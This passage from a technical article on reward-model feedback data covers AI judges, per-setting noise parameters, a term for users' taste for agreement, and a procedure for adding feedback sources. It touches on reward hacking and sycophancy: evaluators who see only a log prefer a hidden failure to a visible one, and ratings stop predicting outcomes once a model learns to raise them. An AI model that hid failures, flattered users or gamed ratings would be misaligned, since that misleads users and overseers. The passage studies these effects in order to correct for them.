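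With the real complaints, a larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time, up from 70% without them, and a smaller model fixed it 53% of the time, up from 26%. The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. A strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It preferred the successful revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

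Those two figures probably shouldn't be given much weight. Ties counted as failures, and an AI judge also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa 0.24). For the inserted errors, agreement was higher (kappa 0.81), and the judge preferred the successful revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. The inserted-error results are firmer evidence that AI judges miss real corrections, but they don't show that judges miss most of them.

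The same AI judge could usually recognise a correction to an inserted error once it had a description of the error. A developer can therefore improve an AI judge by showing it the user's complaint, provided the complaint also applies to other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, other users may still want cheese. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

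These results also suggest which items to send to people. In another test with inserted errors, a judge picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it would have needed the complaint. Suppose human judges would be right 90% of the time on both sorts of item, and a developer can collect 100 human judgements. Using them on the harder items would produce about 18 more correct labels than relying on the judge, compared with about 2 more on the easier items.

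The developer has to predict which items are hard, though, and routing items this way makes the two sets of judgments difficult to combine. If people judge all the hard items and AI judges all the easy ones, nobody can tell whether the two apply the same standard. A random sample of items should therefore go to both.

### A separate β for each setting

If two settings differ only in noise, the developer can use one reward for both and give each setting its own β, as can be done for annotators. The algorithm in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* can do this by alternately improving the reward with β fixed and β with the reward fixed.

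This works only if the setting scales every gap by the same factor. In the installation example, evaluators with full records prefer stopping to a visible failure by 5, while those with only the log prefer it by 2. Fitting this comparison requires a β of 0.4 for the second group. But the second group also prefers the hidden failure to the visible one by 2, while the first group prefers the visible one by 1, and fitting that requires a β of −2. Both comparisons concern the same task, so letting β depend on the prompt as well wouldn't help.

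The paper interprets a β of zero or below as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial judgement. That reading would be unfair to these evaluators, who answer sensibly given what they can see. A low β would reduce their influence without correcting for what they are judging, as with annotators whose tastes differ from the group's.

A richer model can let the setting change what counts:

log-odds that A beats B = β[r(A) − r(B) + w × (agreement in A − agreement in B)]

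Here "agreement" measures how far an answer endorses what the user already thinks. The weight w is zero for annotators, and the developer estimates it for users. Later training can use r alone, which leaves out users' extra taste for agreement. However, setting w to zero for annotators makes their judgements the standard. The developer can learn from the data that users care more about agreement than annotators do, but must still decide whether a chatbot should satisfy that preference.

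### Adding a new source of feedback

A developer who wants to add clicks, delayed ratings or AI judgements to an existing dataset could proceed as follows.

1. **Record the setting with each judgement.** The record should include who or what gave it, when, what they could see, which model wrote the answer, and who saw the buttons but didn't click. Dates matter because preference data can go out of date quickly. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, predicted only 57% of the choices about existing conversations in the October batch. Adding that batch to the training data raised the figure to 72%.

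2. **Collect judgements of the same items in every setting.** As in a test of formats, it is best to change one circumstance at a time, for example by giving randomly chosen annotators the full record. The items should include pairs in which the suspected influences conflict, such as a blunt correct answer and a flattering wrong one. Some of the items also need several judgements. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs where three annotators agreed, training had raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%. When the test used one annotator's verdict for each pair, accuracy stayed at 59%.

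3. **Fit the data with and without a setting effect.** The developer can compare a single curve, a separate β for each setting, and a model in which the setting also changes what counts. If a separate β predicts held-out judgements of the shared items as well as the richest model does, the settings probably differ mainly in noise. If the richest model is clearly better, people in the two settings are probably judging different things, and the developer has to choose which of those things to train on.

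4. **Check whether each source predicts the outcome of interest.** For shopping advice, the outcome might be whether customers keep the product, and for a coding agent, whether the bug comes back. This check needs repeating after training. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people's immediate ratings correlated with the quality of their decisions when they used the chatbot trained with hindsight. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation. A rating that predicts good outcomes before training may stop predicting them once a model has learned to raise it.
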